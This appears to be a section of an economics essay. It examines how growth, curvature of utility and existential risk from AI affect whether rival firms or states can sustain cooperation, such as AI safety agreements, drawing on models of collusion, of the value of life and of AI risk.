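Actual share prices are harder to read as evidence of patience, as the rest of Chen's model illustrates. Each year there is a small chance of an AI "singularity" that raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving that investor 25 percent poorer. AI stocks pay more in that event, when investors most need the money. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times. A risk of extinction narrows the gap because nobody collects dividends afterwards.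 If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

The same household, with the same β and curvature, holds both kinds of stock, so the difference between the two ratios comes from what the stocks pay and when. Similarly, the effective rate k is a property of the stake rather than the player. A firm might give a lot of weight to the future of its AI business and very little to the future of an older product, so it could cooperate reliably in the AI market while cheating in the older one.

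AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*, and Chen warns in the preface that a proposition about blocking AI development is wrong as stated. The pricing formula doesn't depend on that proposition. The formula also breaks down where it should, giving an infinite price if the yearly factor reaches 1 and k falls to zero.

### Passing spikes and lasting growth

Growing stakes help cooperation because more is at stake in the future than in the present. Cooperation is harder when the market is unusually large now and will soon shrink.

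*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models this case. At the start of each period, firms learn how strong demand is and then set their prices. Demand in each period is independent of demand in earlier periods. A firm's gain from undercutting the others rises with current demand. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand and so do not change with current demand. Above some level of demand, each firm would gain more from undercutting the monopoly price than it would lose from the punishment.

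The firms can still cooperate at that point by agreeing on a lower price, which reduces what each could gain by cheating until cheating is no longer worthwhile. The "price war" in Rotemberg and Saloner's title is this agreed price cut, which leaves firms earning less than a monopoly would but more than they would under open competition.

Two firms that share a market equally can serve as an example. Suppose demand jumps to S times its normal level for one round and then returns to normal. Cheating gains S times a firm's normal profit, and the price war that follows costs δ/(1 − δ) times that profit, so the monopoly price survives if

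δ/(1 − δ) ≥ S.

With a one-year lag and a discount rate of 4 percent, the firms could withstand a spike to about 25 times normal demand. At 46 percent, the rate that goes with 30 percent growth, they could withstand a spike to only 1.7 times normal demand. A boom elsewhere in the economy would therefore make them much more vulnerable to a sudden surge in their own market.

Buyers can create such a spike on purpose. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. This made each auction worth more and delayed the next chance to punish a supplier that broke the agreement.

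Lasting growth has the opposite effect. If demand grows at a steady yearly rate γ and firms meet once a year, Ivaldi and colleagues show that the threshold for two firms falls from 1/2 to

1/(2(1 + γ)),

which is 0.38 at 30 percent growth. This condition assumes that no new firm enters the market.

Firms in real markets can often predict booms and slumps. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let both current demand and expected future demand change over time. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but they find that firms have the most trouble colluding in recessions, because a price war costs little when profits are about to fall anyway. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

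Both random and predictable swings in demand make cooperation harder than steady demand would. If demand moves 30 percent above and below its average at random, the threshold for two firms is 0.57 under the formula in Ivaldi and colleagues' report. If it alternates predictably between high and low, the threshold is about 0.59, because a firm at the peak knows that punishment will begin in a year of low demand.

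*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) combines the two views in a model where demand switches at random between phases of fast and slow growth. The highest prices that firms can sustain tend to rise in booms if fast growth this year makes fast growth next year more likely, and tend to fall in booms if slow growth usually follows fast growth. Bagwell and Staiger interpret Rotemberg and Saloner's result as describing brief shocks within a longer phase.

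The evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which came when demand was high, and to cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of a broad set of US manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in concentrated industries in either booms or recessions.

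An AI boom that rivals expect to last would be closer to steady growth than to a spike, because a firm considering cheating would compare today's market with the larger one it expects next year. Cooperation would be most at risk near the end of the boom, when the market is at its largest and firms expect it to stop growing or shrink. A single huge contract during the boom could also act as a spike.

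Limits on capacity could reverse these results. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2003) adds such limits to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. When every firm already sells nearly all it can produce, its rivals have little spare capacity to take its customers, so a price war does it little harm. If capacity is tight enough, collusion is therefore hardest in booms. AI firms that are short of computing power might likewise be unable to credibly threaten to flood the market, although the same shortage would limit what a firm could gain by cheating.

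### The growth of AI revenue

The revenue of the leading AI companies has recently grown far faster than any economy. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold, a continuously compounded rate of roughly 170 percent a year.

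If the stakes of cooperation grew that fast, a boom would not threaten it. With a curvature of 1.5, the owners' consumption would have to grow by more than 110 percent a year before ηg exceeded γ. But k depends on the growth that rivals expect from now on, and this pace can't last. Five more years of it would take the two firms' combined revenue well past the world's current output. Anthropic's growth has already slowed (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

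Revenue is also a poor measure of what the firms would gain by cooperating. The repeated game depends on differences between payoffs, such as R − P, which is what a firm loses when cooperation gives way to open rivalry. A firm's revenue can grow quickly while it makes no profit. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters even though its revenue grew by about half, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.2 billion, though the Associated Press attributes $94 billion of that loss to an accounting adjustment (*Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

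The firms could still gain a lot from cooperation despite these losses, some of which probably come from the rivalry itself. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. If each firm would charge more and build less without the other, then R − P could be large even while both lose money. If the agreement is about slowing AI development, much of the gain would be a lower risk of disaster, which need not rise or fall with revenue.

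A growing market also attracts new firms, which then share in any gains from cooperation. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two incumbents who face a chance μ in each round that an entrant will force the price down to cost for that round. The incumbents' threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ). If μ is 50 percent, the threshold is two-thirds, the same as for three permanent rivals.

Entry can do more damage than that. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) studies two incumbents in a growing market that a third firm will join once the market is large enough. The incumbents may be unable to collude before the entry, even when all three firms could collude perfectly after it. If one incumbent cheats, the price war that follows makes the market less attractive and delays the newcomer. For a while, this punishment is more profitable than cooperating, because each of two openly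 competing firms earns 1/9 of a unit of profit in a market of standard size, while each of three colluding firms would earn only 1/12.

This result has exceptions. Vasconcelos finds that if the market grows extremely fast, the firms can collude perfectly both before and after entry. Capuano, studying a similar problem, found that with harsher punishments than a simple return to competition, growth still lowers the discount factor that collusion requires. But competition authorities have tended to treat growth as an obstacle to collusion. In 1999 the European Commission blocked a merger between the British tour operators Airtours and First Choice, partly because it thought slow growth and high barriers to entry would help the remaining firms collude. A European court overturned the decision in 2002, after finding that the market was growing strongly and that new firms could enter it easily.

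The risk that a new technology makes the whole market obsolete also offsets growth. If the market doubles every year but has a 50 percent chance of disappearing each year, the two effects cancel, and the firms are as likely to cooperate as in a market that neither grows nor faces this risk. A risk that high is plausible in AI, where companies replace their own best models within months.

Investors seem to expect most of the profits to come later. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Since the company runs at a loss, nearly all of that value must come from future profits, and in this sense its owners look very patient. But only the part of the value that OpenAI would lose if cooperation broke down can deter it from cheating. An investor who expects OpenAI to defeat its rivals outright is paying for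 profits that wouldn't come from cooperation, because no rivals would be left.

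## Diminishing returns to winning, and the value of survival

So far, we have used curvature (η) to compare a dollar today with a dollar in a richer year. It also applies to dollars within the same year. If a player's whole income depends on a rivalry, going from losing to sharing is worth more than going from sharing to winning everything, so the player has less reason to cheat.

### Curvature within the game

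In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose that the payoffs are all that each player has to consume in a round. The threshold then has to use the utility of each payoff:

δ* = [u(T) − u(R)]/[u(T) − u(P)].

With linear utility this is still 0.5. With log utility (η = 1) it is

(log 5 − log 3)/(log 5 − log 1) = 0.51/1.61 = 0.32.

With η = 2, utility is −1/c, so the three payoffs bring −0.2, −0.33 and −1, and the threshold is 0.13/0.8 = 0.17.

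The cheater still gains 2 units today and loses 2 units in every later round. But with η = 2, going from 3 to 5 adds only 0.13 to utility, while going from 3 to 1 takes away 0.67, five times as much. The players can therefore cooperate if all later rounds together count for a fifth as much as today's. (The discount factor here applies to utility, so in an economy without growth it reflects only pure time preference and the ending risk.)

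Making everyone richer does not by itself strengthen this effect. If the payoffs are 500, 300 and 100, the thresholds are the same as before, because multiplying consumption by m multiplies every difference in utility by m^(1 − η), and that factor cancels out of the ratio.

The effect also fades if the players have other income. With η = 2 the threshold simplifies to

δ* = [(T − R)/(T − P)] × P/R,

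which is the linear threshold times the ratio of the punishment payoff to the cooperative one. An outside income of 10 a round makes that ratio 11/13 and the threshold 0.42. An outside income of 100 makes it 101/103 and the threshold 0.49, almost what it was with linear utility. Curvature within the game therefore matters for a founder whose wealth is nearly all in one company, or for a state that could lose a war. It hardly matters for a pension fund with 1 percent of its money in the company.

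A boom can help or hinder cooperation between rivals, depending on where their income comes from. If their other income rises sharply while the payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 1, the threshold rises back towards 0.5, and growth also makes cooperation harder by raising the discount rate. If the rivalry still decides their whole income and that income grows with the economy, the threshold stays low and the effective rate is k = ρ + (η − 1)g, as for any stake that keeps pace with consumption. The table assumes growth of 30 percent and a ρ of 1 percent.

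| Curvature (η) | δ*, stakes a small part of income | δ*, stakes the whole income | Longest lag, small part | Longest lag, whole income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 69 years | 115 years |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.1 years | 4.3 years |

Higher curvature still shortens the lag that rivals can tolerate, but much less when everything they have is at stake.

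### Rivals that meet in several markets

In *On Interdependent Supergames*, Spagnolo (1999) considers firms that care less about each extra dollar of profit the more they already make, and proves that meeting in several markets always makes it easier for them to collude. It can even make collusion possible in all of the markets when it would otherwise be possible in none. Diversified shareholders might not want a firm to value profit this way, but taxes, managers' pay and imperfect financial markets can all push it in that direction.

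An example with η = 2 shows how. A firm sells in two markets, each of which pays it 5, 3 or 1. If it has a different rival in each, it can cheat one and keep cooperating with the other. Its total profit rises from 6 to 8 for one round and then falls to 4, which gives a threshold of

(1/6 − 1/8)/(1/4 − 1/8) = 0.33.

If it meets the same rival in both markets, and that rival punishes any breach in both, the firm does best to cheat in both at once. Its profit then goes from 6 to 10 and afterwards down to 2, and the threshold is

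(1/6 − 1/10)/(1/2 − 1/10) = 0.17.

With a discount factor of 0.2, the firm could not cooperate with either of two separate rivals, but it could cooperate with a common rival in both markets. With linear utility, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to cooperate in either case.

Spagnolo extends the result beyond prices to other repeated games in which a gain in one game is worth less to players who are doing well in another. Two governments might therefore find an arms limit easier to keep if a breach would also end their trade with each other.

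### Patience that depends on payoffs

The Ramsey rule treats pure time preference, ρ, as fixed. People might instead become more or less patient as they get richer, in which case a boom would change ρ as well as the value of a dollar. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, study games in which each player's discount factor depends on what happens in the current round. The value of a sequence of outcomes is

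v(a₀, a₁, …) = g(a₀) + β(a₀)·v(a₁, a₂, …),

where g(a₀) is the payoff from today's outcome (not a growth rate) and β(a₀) is the weight that the player gives to everything afterwards.

If doing well makes players less patient, they may do better in a prisoner's dilemma by taking turns defecting than by cooperating in every round. A player who does well today cares less about tomorrow, so it is efficient to let the other player do well next.

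If doing well makes players more patient, an early lead grows. The player who is ahead cares more about the future, so efficiency requires giving that player an ever larger share of future payoffs, until the other gets less than it could secure alone and abandons the arrangement. Only players who always do equally well avoid this. Kochov and Song show that when success makes players more patient, constant mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome they can sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, however patient they are.

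Economists disagree about whether wealth makes people more or less patient. Irving Fisher thought that present needs weigh more heavily on the poor, which implies that wealth makes people more patient. Milton Friedman favoured the opposite assumption, which has since become common in models of economic growth, as Kochov and Song (2020) note in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, an earlier version of the paper. The later version mentions an experiment in which making people happier may have made them more patient, which loosely supports Fisher.

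The disagreement matters little during a fast boom, because the growth term would be much larger than a change of a few points in ρ. It could matter more after the boom, when growth is slow again and everyone is much richer.

### The risk of trusting a rival

Rivals who could sustain cooperation may still be afraid to start it. The threshold δ* does not include S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other cheats, because neither player receives S while both cooperate. But a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate has to consider S.

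Suppose a player chooses between the grim trigger and always cheating, and thinks the rival is equally likely to do either. Adding up the payoffs against both kinds of rival, the grim trigger is the better choice if

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

Game theorists call cooperation "risk-dominant" above this value. The table sets S at 0.5 because consuming nothing would give a utility of minus infinity when η is 1 or more.

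| Utility | δ* (cooperation is possible) | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Log (η = 1) | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| η = 2 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Moderate curvature lowers both thresholds, but strong curvature makes cooperation feel riskier even though it is easier to sustain. With η = 2, falling from 1 to 0.5 lowers utility by one unit, which is more than rising from 1 to 5 adds. A player facing that loss may cheat out of fear, even with no hope of getting ahead.

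Faster growth makes this fear more important. For two rivals with η = 2 and a one-year lag, whose whole income is at stake and grows with the economy, 2 percent growth means each should cooperate if it sees at least a 4 percent chance that the other will. At 30 percent growth, each should still cooperate if it sees a chance of at least 37 percent.

Although other income raises δ*, an outside income of 100 a round lowers the risk-dominance threshold from 0.63 to 0.55, because being cheated is no longer a disaster. A boom that made everyone secure could therefore help wary rivals start cooperating, even though it would give them less to lose by cheating later.

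Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a critical discount factor that is always above the standard δ* and finds that it predicts behaviour well in an experiment. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) links this higher threshold to a strategy called "Semi-Grim", in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, cheat after mutual cheating, and otherwise choose at random. But *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) finds that a different threshold is useful when players can talk before they choose, as firms and governments often can. And since laboratory payments are small compared with what the subjects own, such experiments provide little evidence about strong curvature.

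### The abundance argument

Diminishing returns also support a more hopeful view of an AI boom. If advanced AI makes total wealth enormous, a share should be nearly as good as all of it, and nobody should risk much to get the rest. The argument is strongest if utility has a ceiling, as it does in the standard utility function when η is above 1. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets that ceiling using what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. With η = 2, if today's average US consumption brings a utility of 6, infinite consumption would bring 7.

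Suppose two rivals each consume 1 unit today, and AI will raise the total available to them to 100. They can split it equally or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes everything and the loser stays at 1. The table gives the chance of winning above which a rival would prefer to fight.

| Utility | Total of 100 | Total of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49% | 50% |
| Log (η = 1) | 85% | 92% |
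| η = 1.5 | 95% | 99.6% |
| η = 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

Two rivals can't both have a 95 percent chance of winning, so at least one of them should want to share unless it is badly overconfident. With η = 2, even a guaranteed 1 percent of the larger total is slightly better than a 99 percent chance of getting all of it.

These numbers depend on the loser staying poor. If a fight over the total of 100 would leave the winner with 80 and the loser with 20, the chance of winning needed to make fighting worthwhile with η = 2 falls from 99 percent to 80 percent. Abundance therefore makes rivals more willing to share only if sharing makes them much richer than losing would. Likewise, raising all the payoffs in proportion in the repeated game leaves the threshold unchanged.

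A more basic objection is that some goals have no diminishing returns. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live good lives may value the second half of the world's resources as much as the first. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay on Jones's model, notes that total utilitarians (who add up everyone's welfare) see diminishing returns to consumption but not to population. The linear row of the table applies to such an actor, and a fight is attractive at even odds. A state that cares about its rank or relative power may be equally hard to satisfy.

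Abundance could even make such goals matter more. With η = 2, a fourfold rise in consumption cuts the utility of any given share of it to a quarter. An actor who wants both comfort and influence would then value influence four times as much relative to that share. So the argument probably applies better to shareholders than to people who want to shape the future.

Fear of being conquered is a further obstacle. Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced technology, argued in a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that this fear may lead a country to pay for war and dangerous technology however rich its people are. In the game, abundance raises R and T but may not raise S.

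### Why growth does not discount survival

The rate at which growth reduces the utility of an extra dollar does not apply to the value of being alive. Economists express the value of a year of life in dollars by dividing its utility by the utility of one more dollar, or u(c)/u′(c). Jones estimates this value at about $250,000 for an average American, roughly six times yearly consumption.

This calculation needs a utility function in which life is better than death. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the usual function:

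u(c) = ū + c^(1 − η)/(1 − η).

Dividing by marginal utility, c^(−η), gives

u(c)/u′(c) = ū·c^η + c/(1 − η).

When η is above 1, the first term soon dominates, so the money value of a year of life eventually grows at about ηg. The Ramsey rule discounts future money at ρ + ηg. The growth terms cancel, leaving a discount rate of ρ on future years of life, or ρ + h if something else might end the relationship first.

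For example, at 30 percent growth, consumption quadruples in 4.6 years. With η = 2, the value of a year of life rises 18-fold in that time, from $240,000 to $4.3 million. If ρ is 1 percent, a dollar 4.6 years away is worth 6 cents today. The later year of life is therefore worth about $258,000 today, slightly more than a year of life now, because the person will be enjoying life a little more.

If breaking an agreement would put the players' lives at risk, they should become more careful as a boom continues, because the profits from cheating add less utility while the danger does not shrink. In this example, an average American with 40 years left to live would today need about 2.4 years' consumption to accept a 1 percent risk of death. After consumption had quadrupled, the figure would be nearly 11 years of the new, higher consumption.

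The ending risk, h, still applies. With an outside risk of 10 percent a year and a ρ of 1 percent, two players with a threshold of 0.5 could tolerate a lag of about six years, regardless of the growth rate.

### How much risk a boom would justify

Jones uses the same value of life to ask how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. All the gains and risks arrive at once, so the only choice is how many years' worth to take. The best choice is to add years until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, this means adding years until that value rises from 6 to 10.

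With log utility this takes 40 years of AI growth, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one in three chance of extinction. With η = 2, the value of life rises much faster, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With η = 3 it should stop after 2.4 years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all under any of the three curvatures. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the results mainly show how sensitive the choice is to curvature and risk.

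Jones's second model spreads growth over time and treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept. He computed the rows for 1.01, 2 and 3, and his formula gives the row for 1.5.

| Curvature (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
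|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When curvature is well above 1, faster growth justifies little extra risk. At a curvature of 1.5, growth of 30 percent instead of 10 would raise the acceptable risk only from 10.3 to 14.1 percent. Longer lives justify much more risk because their returns don't diminish in the same way. If rivals expect AI to cure diseases as well as make them rich, abundance gives them less reason for caution than the second and third columns suggest.

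Patience can make a government more or less cautious, depending on whether AI also extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that future generations count for more, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with η = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because a patient society gives great weight to the longer lives of future generations.

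The simpler model is probably too favourable to AI because it assumes no growth without it. The essay that extends Jones's work adds ordinary growth of 2 percent, which shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 in one case. It also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth of 30 percent. The pause raises welfare only where curvature is relatively low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, the loss from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety.

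Jones leaves out spending on safety. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, covers it, starting from the fact that American policymakers typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of output each year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

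### When growth acts like patience

Over longer periods, the rising value of life could make a richer world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner who decides each year how much of the economy's potential consumption to give up for safety. Better technology raises both potential consumption and the danger. At first, people are poor and the future is not yet worth much, so the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

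In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if η is above 1. The planner compares the utility of 1 percent more consumption with the damage from a 1 percent rise in risk. When η is above 1, that utility shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilization approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore keeps lowering the yearly risk, fast enough that its sum over all time is finite. When η is 1 or below, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

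Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with η = 1.5, ρ = 2 percent and technology growing at 2 percent. They set today's yearly risk to humanity's survival at about 0.1 percent and have it peak in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving in this case is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period.

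They also find that a permanent proportional rise in technology changes safety policy about as much as an equal proportional cut in ρ. So when survival is at stake, getting richer has much the same effect as becoming more patient. Growth has the opposite effect on the value of a constant sum of money.

An AI boom might not fit the model so well, because part of the danger may come from developing new technologies and not just from having them. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress could raise or lower the total risk. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and may easily be high. But they add, in a passage from that version that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the danger from experiments if the risk grows more than in proportion to the number run at once. That could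 well describe several companies racing to build advanced AI.

The larger problem is that the planner decides for everyone and so has no rivals to cooperate with. Shulman criticized an early version of the paper for this reason, according to *Book Review: Existential Risk and Growth*. He argued that if the world made such decisions together, it would already spend far more on clean energy research, pandemic defences and technical AI safety, and companies would feel no competitive pressure to take risks with other people's lives.

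At $100,000 per person, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans. A company that considers only the lives of its 10,000 owners and employees would count the same risk as a loss of $1 billion. Such a company could break a safety agreement for a profit of a few billion dollars, even if everyone in it valued their own life at the usual rate.

Jones's model implies that very rich owners should be less willing than others to gamble with their lives. With η = 2, someone who consumes a hundred times the average would want more than $1 billion to accept a 1 percent risk of death. If these owners race anyway, they may think the danger is much smaller than 1 percent, or expect a rival to create the danger whatever they do. They may also want something from winning that more consumption could not give them.

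## Growth that is delayed, uncertain or unevenly shared

Expected growth lowers a payoff's present value only if it comes before the payoff. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for five years and then jumps permanently to 30 percent, with pure time preference (ρ) of 1 percent and curvature (η) of 1.5 as before. A dollar due in four years is worth 85 cents today, the same as without the boom. A dollar due in ten years is worth 8 cents instead of 67. The boom therefore doesn't change the present value of punishment over the next five years, but it removes most of the value of later punishment.

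When growth changes over time, the test for cooperation needs a more general form. Take a steady stream of one unit a year, and let A be the present value of the part that arrives before the other side can respond, and B the value of the rest. Cheating gains T − R during the first stretch and loses R − P during the second, so it does not pay if

B/(A + B) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = δ*.

Cooperation requires a large enough share of the stream's value to fall after the response lag. With constant growth, this share is exp(−kτ), the discount factor used so far. The table gives the share for constant stakes and a one-year lag.

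| Boom starts | Share of value after the lag |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.96 |
| In 20 years | 0.93 |
| In 10 years | 0.90 |
| In 5 years | 0.84 |
| In 2 years | 0.75 |
| Now | 0.63 |

A boom five years away weakens cooperation today about as much as steady 10 percent growth would. Two rivals with a threshold of 0.5 could cooperate at every date in the table.

### When a later breakdown reaches back to the present

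The table assumes that the players will keep cooperating once the boom arrives. Two firms can do so, but four firms holding up a price need a share of 0.75 and would have only 0.63 during the boom. If they know this, they can foresee that the price will collapse on the day the boom begins. All four then undercut in the last year before that day, as they would in a known last round, and cooperation unravels back to the present. Today's share of 0.84 is above 0.75 but can't sustain cooperation, because it includes profits from future cooperation that will never happen.

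This unraveling needs strong assumptions, and relaxing any one of them can rescue the agreement.

One assumption is that the boom lasts. If growth returned to 2 percent after three years, the share on the day the boom began would be 0.90, and the four firms could hold their price throughout. If the boom lasted ten years, the share that day would be only 0.67.

Another assumption is that everyone knows when the boom will start. Suppose instead that it has a 10 percent chance of starting in any year, so that the average wait is ten years. The firms can then treat the start of the boom as a risk that cooperation will end, which raises the effective discount rate from 4 to 14 percent and gives a discount factor of about 0.87. Four firms can then cooperate until the boom starts, whereas they could not cooperate at all if they knew it would start in exactly ten years.

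The unraveling also depends on cooperation being hard to scale down. Four firms gain nothing by agreeing on a lower price, because the temptation to undercut shrinks in the same proportion as the profit at risk. In many other settings, the temptation shrinks faster than the benefit of cooperating, so less ambitious cooperation is easier to sustain. Suppose players can choose a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1, which gives each of them x more per round than no cooperation, while cheating gains x² once. Full cooperation needs a discount factor of 0.5, but players with a discount factor of 0.1 can still sustain x = 0.11. Even if the discount factor halved every round, they could sustain some cooperation by reducing x each round. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games whose discount factor falls towards zero. For an important class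 of these games, they find the exact condition on the path of discount factors that determines whether players can sustain anything beyond the one-off outcome.

An arms limit that states can tighten or loosen by degrees might weaken gradually as a boom approaches, while an all-or-nothing ban would fail at once. Rivals can also avoid the unraveling if they will still have something to withhold from each other after the breakdown, such as mutually beneficial trade.

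### Growth that reaches infinity at a known date

In some growth models, the growth rate keeps rising until income becomes infinite on a particular date. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates such an economy. Under the assumption that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060.

The simplest path of this kind makes consumption proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of years left. Growth is then 1/D a year, which is 3 percent when 33 years remain, 10 percent when ten remain and 100 percent in the last year but one. The value of an extra unit falls as c^(−η), so a unit that arrives with s years left has a weight proportional to s^η. With ρ = 0, a constant stream from now until the date is worth

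∫₀ᴰ s^η ds = D^(η+1)/(η + 1),

and the part that arrives after the response lag τ is worth (D − τ)^(η+1)/(η + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the condition for cooperation:

(1 − τ/D)^(η+1) ≥ δ*.

For η = 1.5 and δ* = 0.5, this requires τ/D to be at most 0.24, so the condition fails once D is below about 4.1 lags. If the lag is one year, the condition fails when growth reaches 24 percent. Steady growth would have to reach 46 percent, but the threshold is lower here because the players know that growth will keep accelerating. With a three-year lag, the condition fails 12 years before the end, when growth is only 8 percent.

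If the stakes grow in proportion to consumption, each unit's weight is proportional to s^(η−1), and the exponent in the condition drops from η + 1 to η. The rivals then reach the limit at 2.7 lags instead of 4.1.

These limits are the latest points at which cooperation could work if the players expected it to continue. Players who look further ahead will see that cooperation must fail before the date arrives. In an all-or-nothing game, it then unravels from the start, even if the date is decades away.

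Faster responses can prevent this. If the lag shrinks in proportion to D, τ/D stays constant, so a condition that holds today also holds at every later date. If the lag is a tenth of the remaining time, the share of value after the lag is always 0.9^2.5, or 0.77. The rivals would have to respond within a year when ten years remain and within five weeks when one year remains. Software that monitors a rival's prices might keep up for a while, but inspectors who visit a site once a year would not.

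No real economy will reach infinite income, so the date only marks where the model stops applying. Rivals who understand this can't be sure when, or whether, their cooperation will end, and the unraveling requires that certainty.

### A boom that may not come

Suppose the boom has probability p. An extra unit of future consumption keeps its normal value if growth stays ordinary and still has some value if the boom comes, so its expected value is at least (1 − p) times the normal value, however extreme the boom. A rival who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance therefore values any future dollar at least 90 percent as much as a rival who rules it out.

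The table shows the value today of one unit when growth will turn out to be either 2 or 30 percent a year.

| Chance of the boom | Unit due in one year | Unit due in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.63 | 0.01 |

If the boom has a 50% chance of arriving, a unit due in ten years is worth 34 times as much as it would be if the boom were certain. Nearly all of that value comes from the case in which the boom does not arrive.

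Doubt about whether a boom will come can also keep firms cooperating. Suppose the four firms, which could not hold their price during a boom, will learn within the year which growth rate they face. If it is 2 percent, they can cooperate from then on, and that prospect deters undercutting today unless they think the chance of a boom is above about 90 percent. Even ten firms with a one-year lag could hold their price as long as they thought the chance was below about 68 percent.

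The bound applies only to payoffs that would exist without the boom. An AI company might expect its business to be very valuable if AI transforms the economy and worth almost nothing otherwise. Almost everything it could lose by cheating would then come during the boom, when its owners would already be rich, so doubt about whether the boom will come does little to make them patient. A supermarket chain or a national government has far more to lose than the AI company if no boom comes.

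### The precautionary term

Economists usually handle uncertain growth by adding a term to the Ramsey rule. Suppose the growth of consumption over the next year follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ. The expected value of exp(−ηX), where X is that growth, is exp(−ηg + η²σ²/2), so the discount rate becomes

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²σ².

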